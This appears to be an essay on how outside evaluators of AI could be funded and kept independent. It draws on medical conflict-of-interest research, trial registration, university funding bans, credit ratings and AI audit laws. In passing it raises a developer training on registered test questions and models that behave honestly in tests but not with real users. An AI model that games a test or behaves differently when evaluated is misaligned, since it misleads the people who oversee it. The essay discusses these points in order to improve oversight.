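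The trial covered one journal, where reviewers don't know the authors' names. *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the record of a National Academies workshop, describes other experiments in which disclosure made some doctors less willing to prescribe a drug, however rigorous the study was. Sunita Sah, who studies the psychology of disclosure at Cornell, explained at the workshop that readers can't discount a result correctly unless they know how much a conflict biased it. They rarely know this, so they ignore the conflict or overreact to it.

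Disclosure can also change how the person with the conflict of interest behaves. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes advisers who exaggerate because they expect their audience to discount what they say, and others who feel free to be less careful once they have disclosed. Sah found that disclosure increased bias in finance, where many people expect advisers to put themselves first, and reduced it in medicine, where the norm is to put patients first. She thinks disclosure works best when it leads people to avoid conflicts of interest so that they can say they have none.

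A conflict-of-interest policy doesn't always reduce experts' ties to industry. The American Psychiatric Association introduced a new one for the experts revising its manual of mental disorders, but nearly 70% of them had ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous edition, according to *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012).

*Moving towards less biased research* concludes that science relies too much on disclosure, and *The Shadows of Sunlight* argues that ethicists should concentrate on sequestration instead. But disclosure also makes comparisons like Lundh's possible, and these criticisms don't affect that use. AI researchers don't yet disclose their ties fully enough for such a comparison.

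Managing a tie means taking any step between disclosing it and ending it. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* lists the measures that university committees use, such as reducing a researcher's shareholding to below 5%, separating consulting from research, and appointing a committee to oversee the work. In practice, university committees mostly require disclosure.

Contract rules may do more good. Rita Redberg of UCSF told the workshop that the University of California has banned contracts that let a funder control publication. Such a ban would have protected Betty Dong, whose sponsor blocked publication of her thyroid study for years. It also seems to rule out agreements like the one OpenAI published in 2025, which required assessors to get written approval for their papers. But a company may take its project to a university without such a rule.

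### What did trial registration change?

Registering a trial limits bias without changing who funds it. Before the trial starts, the researchers publicly record what they will measure, so others can find out if they later drop a disappointing outcome. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers rarely registered trials, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only two of the 25 published later did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary treatment had also improved, which made it harder for new drugs to show a benefit. Trials that also had company money were no more likely to find a benefit than those without it. This suggests that letting researchers choose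 outcomes afterward can mislead readers regardless of who funds the trial.

Registration works only if somebody checks trials against their registered plans. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project did this for 67 trials in five leading journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Registration also does not stop a company from comparing its drug with a weak rival.

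Before a test, AI evaluators could register the model version, the scoring method and the result that would count as a failure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar plan for every outside evaluation. A register would have shown readers of Chatbot Arena that Meta had tested 27 versions of a model privately. But a developer could train its model on any questions it found in the register, so evaluators would have to keep the questions sealed until the test was over.

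### What happened when universities refused the money?

In the 2000s, several academic units at the University of California (UC) began refusing tobacco money, and UC's president objected that this infringed academic freedom. The Regents, UC's governing board, adopted a compromise in 2007. Units can't impose blanket bans, but scientists must review every proposal to a tobacco company and the campus chancellor must approve it, according to the University of California Office of the President's *Proposals to the Tobacco Industry*. Under the Regents' policy, the chancellor must also give reasons in writing, and UC publishes them.

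By October 2012 only two tobacco industry grants remained on UC's ten campuses, both older than the policy, and no campus reported a new application. Glantz, the professor who received the Brown & Williamson documents and a longtime opponent of tobacco money, celebrated the result in *The entire 10 campus University of California is free of tobacco industry* (2013). Having to justify a grant in public seems to have worked much like a ban, though researchers may have stopped applying for other reasons. They also had state funding available, because California pays for research on tobacco-related disease with a cigarette tax.

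The University of California generally bars its units from refusing a research award because of its source unless the Regents direct them to, according to its Office of the President. A computer science department at Berkeley therefore couldn't ban OpenAI's money on its own, though any professor there could decline it.

The journal *PLoS Medicine* announced in *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) that it would no longer consider papers with tobacco funding. In 2018 the deans of 19 North American public health schools turned down money from a foundation that Philip Morris International had set up (Dyer, *North American public health schools decline funding from tobacco funded foundation*, 2018). Many British universities also refuse tobacco money, but *Conflicted and confused?* points out that their policies often don't specify whether they cover such foundations, e-cigarette makers or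 scholarships. A ban on AI money would be even harder to define, since Google and Microsoft also sell universities email and cloud storage.

Some of the lost research may matter. In *Warning*, a researcher at the University of Alberta accuses anti-tobacco activists of trying to shut down his group, which studied whether smokers could switch to less harmful smokeless tobacco. He has a stake in the dispute, but smokers would still benefit from an answer to his group's question.

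Princeton's reversal is the best documented. In 2022 its trustees voted to "dissociate" from 90 companies because of their business in thermal coal and tar sands, two especially polluting fuels. The university stopped accepting research money from them and announced a new fund for energy research, partly to replace the lost funding (Princeton University, 2022). The list included Exxon but not BP. Princeton had received $26.2 million from 11 oil and gas companies in five years, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Divestment Gets Its Power From the People*.

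In October 2024 Princeton began accepting fossil fuel companies' money again for research with environmental benefits. It said the ban had had "a disparate and unfair impact across our faculty" (quoted in Brinded, 2024, *Princeton University to allow research grants from fossil fuel companies*). The professors interviewed for The Daily Princetonian's *Energy researchers report surprise, enthusiasm at reinstated fossil fuel funding* (2024) had not had serious funding problems. But Sankaran Sundaresan, a chemical engineer who had worked with Exxon for over 30 years, said the ban had set back several projects, including one on making ammonia. He also said no company had ever told him what he could say. Others complained that nobody had consulted them, and one administrator expected companies to be wary of returning.

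In June 2026, Princeton's endowment manager, Princo, dropped its policy of avoiding fossil fuel stocks (Tomlinson and Bonette, *Princeton Reverses Course on Fossil Fuel Divestment*, 2026). Princo's *Update on Net-Zero Endowment Goal* explains that the dissociation vote had never required that policy. In October, the trustees restated their "strong presumption against dissociation", according to The Daily Princetonian's *Trustees advise dissociation committee to ‘quickly dispose’ of some petitions* (2026).

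Princeton banned funding from some companies to penalize their conduct, and nobody measured whether its researchers became more candid. Its experience is therefore mainly evidence of the harm a ban can do to research. The ban hurt a few engineers who worked closely with industry and hardly affected anyone else. A ban on AI companies' money would probably be just as uneven. A philosopher who criticizes OpenAI could work without the money, but a laboratory that tests OpenAI's models with donated credits might have to stop.

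### What goes wrong when the assessed party picks the assessor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another, so an agency that was too strict would lose business. Investors relied on the ratings, and many pension funds could buy only highly rated securities. When American house prices fell, the ratings proved badly wrong. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

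Shopping for a rating can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency has a 10% chance of mistakenly giving a bad security the top rating, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that tries three agencies and publishes the best result has a 27% chance of getting the top rating. Similarly, an AI company that can choose among honest evaluators can pick the one whose methods suit its model.

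*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contract terms to prevent such shopping, and compulsory disclosure and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would help, but a company would still be paying the auditor who judges it.

### Three ways to separate the money

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. A research committee of outside scientists chooses the studies and the teams, which are often at universities. A separate review committee assesses the finished work, and the institute publishes the assessment with the results. Neither committee answers to the sponsors. When industry groups doubted two major studies linking fine particles to early death, the institute had an independent team reanalyze the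 data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, which was unwelcome to the institute's industry sponsors. The institute still depends on both the agency and the industry continuing to fund it.

US drug review relies on compulsory fees. Since 1992, companies applying to sell a drug have had to pay the FDA to review their evidence. The fee doesn't depend on the decision, and a company that dislikes the decision can't apply to another US regulator. But companies still design and run most of the trials, so the fee separates payment from judgment only at the FDA's final review.

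The FDA also negotiates its review deadlines with the industry every five years, when Congress renews the fees. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their analysis.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors in the United States, is funded by a levy on public companies and broker-dealers. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget, each public company's share depends mainly on its market value, and a company that refuses to pay faces legal action. The board uses the money to inspect auditors' work, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Under a similar system for AI, Anthropic could still hire Accenture as its auditor, and the levy would fund a separate body to check Accenture's work.

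Voluntary pools have a worse record. Workshop participants heard that two institutions where Lisa Bero had worked tried to pool companies' research money, but the companies withdrew, presumably because they could no longer get recognition or influence. One hospital ran a central fund, but it revealed the donor after each award and made the doctor write a thank-you note. Meta put $130 million in a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

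### How a levy could pay a university lab

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for AI evaluation, divided into five accounts. Suppose, using invented figures, that Congress charges four AI companies 0.1% of their combined revenue of $100 billion, which raises $100 million a year. The largest company, with revenue of $40 billion, pays $40 million.

| Account | Yearly amount | What a university could do with it |
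|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | $60 million | Lead a test or join one as a specialist |
| Reserve for repeats and incidents | $15 million | Repeat a disputed test, or retest after a fix |
| Shared methods and training | $12 million | Check test methods and train evaluators |
| Public reporting | $3 million | Analyze results across companies |
| Administration and oversight | $10 million | Little, except supply experts for committees |

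A university lab wants to repeat other evaluators' tests of unsafe medical advice and of AI agents. Under a scheme like this, it would get paid as follows:

1. The fund's administrator asks for bids to test all four companies' models every three months.
2. The lab submits a plan with its methods, staff, conflicts of interest and price.
3. A committee on which companies have no vote checks that the bidders are competent, then compares prices. A company can object that the lab has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but can't pick a replacement.
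4. The lab runs the tests. If a company withholds something it needs, an arbitrator decides, and the lab can report that it had too little evidence to judge.
5. The fund pays when the lab finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its report, whatever the report concludes.

At the prices assumed earlier, one round of the medical questionnaire, the doctors' marking and the agent test costs $19,175 per company. Sixteen rounds a year cost about $307,000, and three staff at $150,000 each add $450,000. If the university charges 40% for overhead, the total is about $1.06 million, or 7% of the reserve. If the lab finds that the largest company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company still owes its $40 million, whereas it could leave a voluntary pool and reduce the funding by 40%.

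The levy wouldn't remove every pressure. The companies could lobby together for a small levy or a lenient administrator, and a professor might still hope for a research grant from one of them. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the levy, since they work for organizations that evaluate AI and could receive money from it.

### Could universities qualify under the new laws?

American lawmakers have taken up the idea of independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies licensed or designated to check AI systems against set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues summarize the main laws and proposals as they stood in October 2026.

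| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | The state designates IVOs, but no company has to use one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need yearly outside audits of catastrophic risks from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | The state can select up to five IVOs for a pilot |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | IVOs licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation audit frontier models twice a year |
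| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department assess very large developers every six months |

A university laboratory could plausibly qualify as an IVO in California, which requires IVOs to show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". But it might get no work from the designation, because the law doesn't oblige anyone to hire an IVO. Illinois will create demand for audits, and it requires auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies. Much will depend on whether regulators apply that test to the laboratory or to the whole university. A Berkeley laboratory might take no company money while other Berkeley professors do and the University of California has a systemwide contract with OpenAI.

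The federal discussion draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. That could matter to a university whose lawyers are reluctant to defend a researcher against a company, as UCSF's were in Dong's case. The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

Most of these measures concern catastrophic risks, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon. A bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would reportedly let the government act only on an imminent risk that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Academics do much of their work on bias, medicine and misinformation, so they would have little to do in an audit limited to catastrophic risks.

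Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives academics a clearer right to company data. Researchers studying risks to society in the EU can apply to a national regulator for internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they need the data. The platform can propose different data, but the regulator decides. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which Article 40 also protects.

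These rights don't cover AI models as such, and would apply to a chatbot only if the Commission classed it, or its search function, as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. Even then, researchers could get records of how the service affects people, but probably not the model's parameters. For studying emotional dependence on chatbots, the records would be more useful than the parameters.

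### Which jobs suit universities?

| Job | Access needed | Money needed | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that tests are valid | Open-weight models, other evaluators' data, records of real incidents | A small team for several years | Levy or public grants |
| Repeating others' results | The original test and the same model version | From hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands per test, plus staff | Levy reserve |
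| Training evaluators | Open-weight models and practice cases | Teachers and scholarships | Tuition, public grants or levy |
| Studying long-run effects | Users' consent and, ideally, company records | Millions of dollars over many years | Public grants or levy |

Checking test methods is probably the work that best suits universities. Kalkar and colleagues name academic labs among the possible "validation institutions", which would find out what a test can and can't show. The heart-drug researchers needed this kind of check on their heartbeat counts. A university AI lab could study whether models that behave honestly in a test also do so with real users. The lab wouldn't need early access to models, and its findings could remain useful after the models it studied were withdrawn.

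Repeating tests is cheap, but academics get little credit for it because journals and promotion committees prefer new results. The work also has to be quick. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading company's releases at about two months, so a team that takes a year may find that the company has withdrawn the model. A law requiring companies to keep old versions available to researchers would help more than extra funding.

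Universities are the obvious place to train evaluators. The current pool is small and overlaps with the companies' staff, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that its members think too much alike. Universities could also teach doctors, teachers and disability specialists to test the products used in their fields. Some graduates would work for AI companies, as most new AI PhDs already do, so the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would still matter.

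Long-run studies suit institutions that expect to exist in twenty years. Surveying 5,000 chatbot users twice a year for five years, at $100 a survey, would cost $5 million before salaries. The models would change several times during the study, so researchers would have to record which ones people used. But whether students who rely on chatbots learn to write may depend more on years of habit than on any one version, and a four-week experiment can't measure the effect of those years.

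### Other funders' interests, and who is left to judge

Avoiding company money doesn't free researchers from their funders' interests. Leber (2026) points out in *How universities can extract themselves from the grips of corporations and Trump* that the federal government has frozen billions of dollars in grants while demanding that universities comply with its wishes. Philanthropists may own shares in AI companies, as the main funders of Coefficient Giving own shares in Anthropic. In September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times alleged that funders linked to the UN's AI panel have interests of their own. Such allegations need the same test as allegations against companies, namely whether the funder could influence the work and whether it did.

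Beliefs and careers can bias people too. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* found that most authors on the subject thought disclosing such interests was necessary but not enough, and that only a narrow majority also endorsed other measures. A researcher who has warned for ten years that AI will cause a catastrophe has a reputation at stake when a test shows a model to be safe, and so does one who has dismissed the danger for just as long.

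Publicly funded research can still produce unwelcome results. Early in the Covid pandemic, governments and nonprofits paid for almost all the trials that gave patients blood plasma from people who had recovered. Quinn Grundy of the University of Toronto told the National Academies' workshop that politicians in India and the United States made plasma available outside the trials, which then had to compete for participants. Political priorities also affected how countries designed their studies, but the researchers published their results anyway, and many of the trials found that the treatment didn't work.

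Strict rules on ties can also exclude the people who know most. A panel that barred anyone with any past or present tie to a large technology company would lose most of the professors whose histories Abdalla and Abdalla could establish, including those whose only tie was a student internship. Counting only recent ties would keep many of them eligible.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which judges whether substances cause cancer, counts employment by an interested company in the previous four years as a conflict of interest. It also counts shares, consulting and some research funding. If it can't find a comparable expert without a conflict, it may invite the conflicted one as a specialist who answers questions but doesn't draft or help decide the conclusions. The agency sensibly checks declarations against recent papers and the internet. Vincent Cogliano, who used to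 work there, described a letter offering to pay an expert through travel expenses so that the fee wouldn't need declaring.

AI evaluators could easily copy this arrangement. A professor who consulted for OpenAI last year may know better than anyone on a review panel how the company trains its models. She could explain the training to the panel and point out tests that wouldn't work, then leave the room before the panel decides whether the model is safe.
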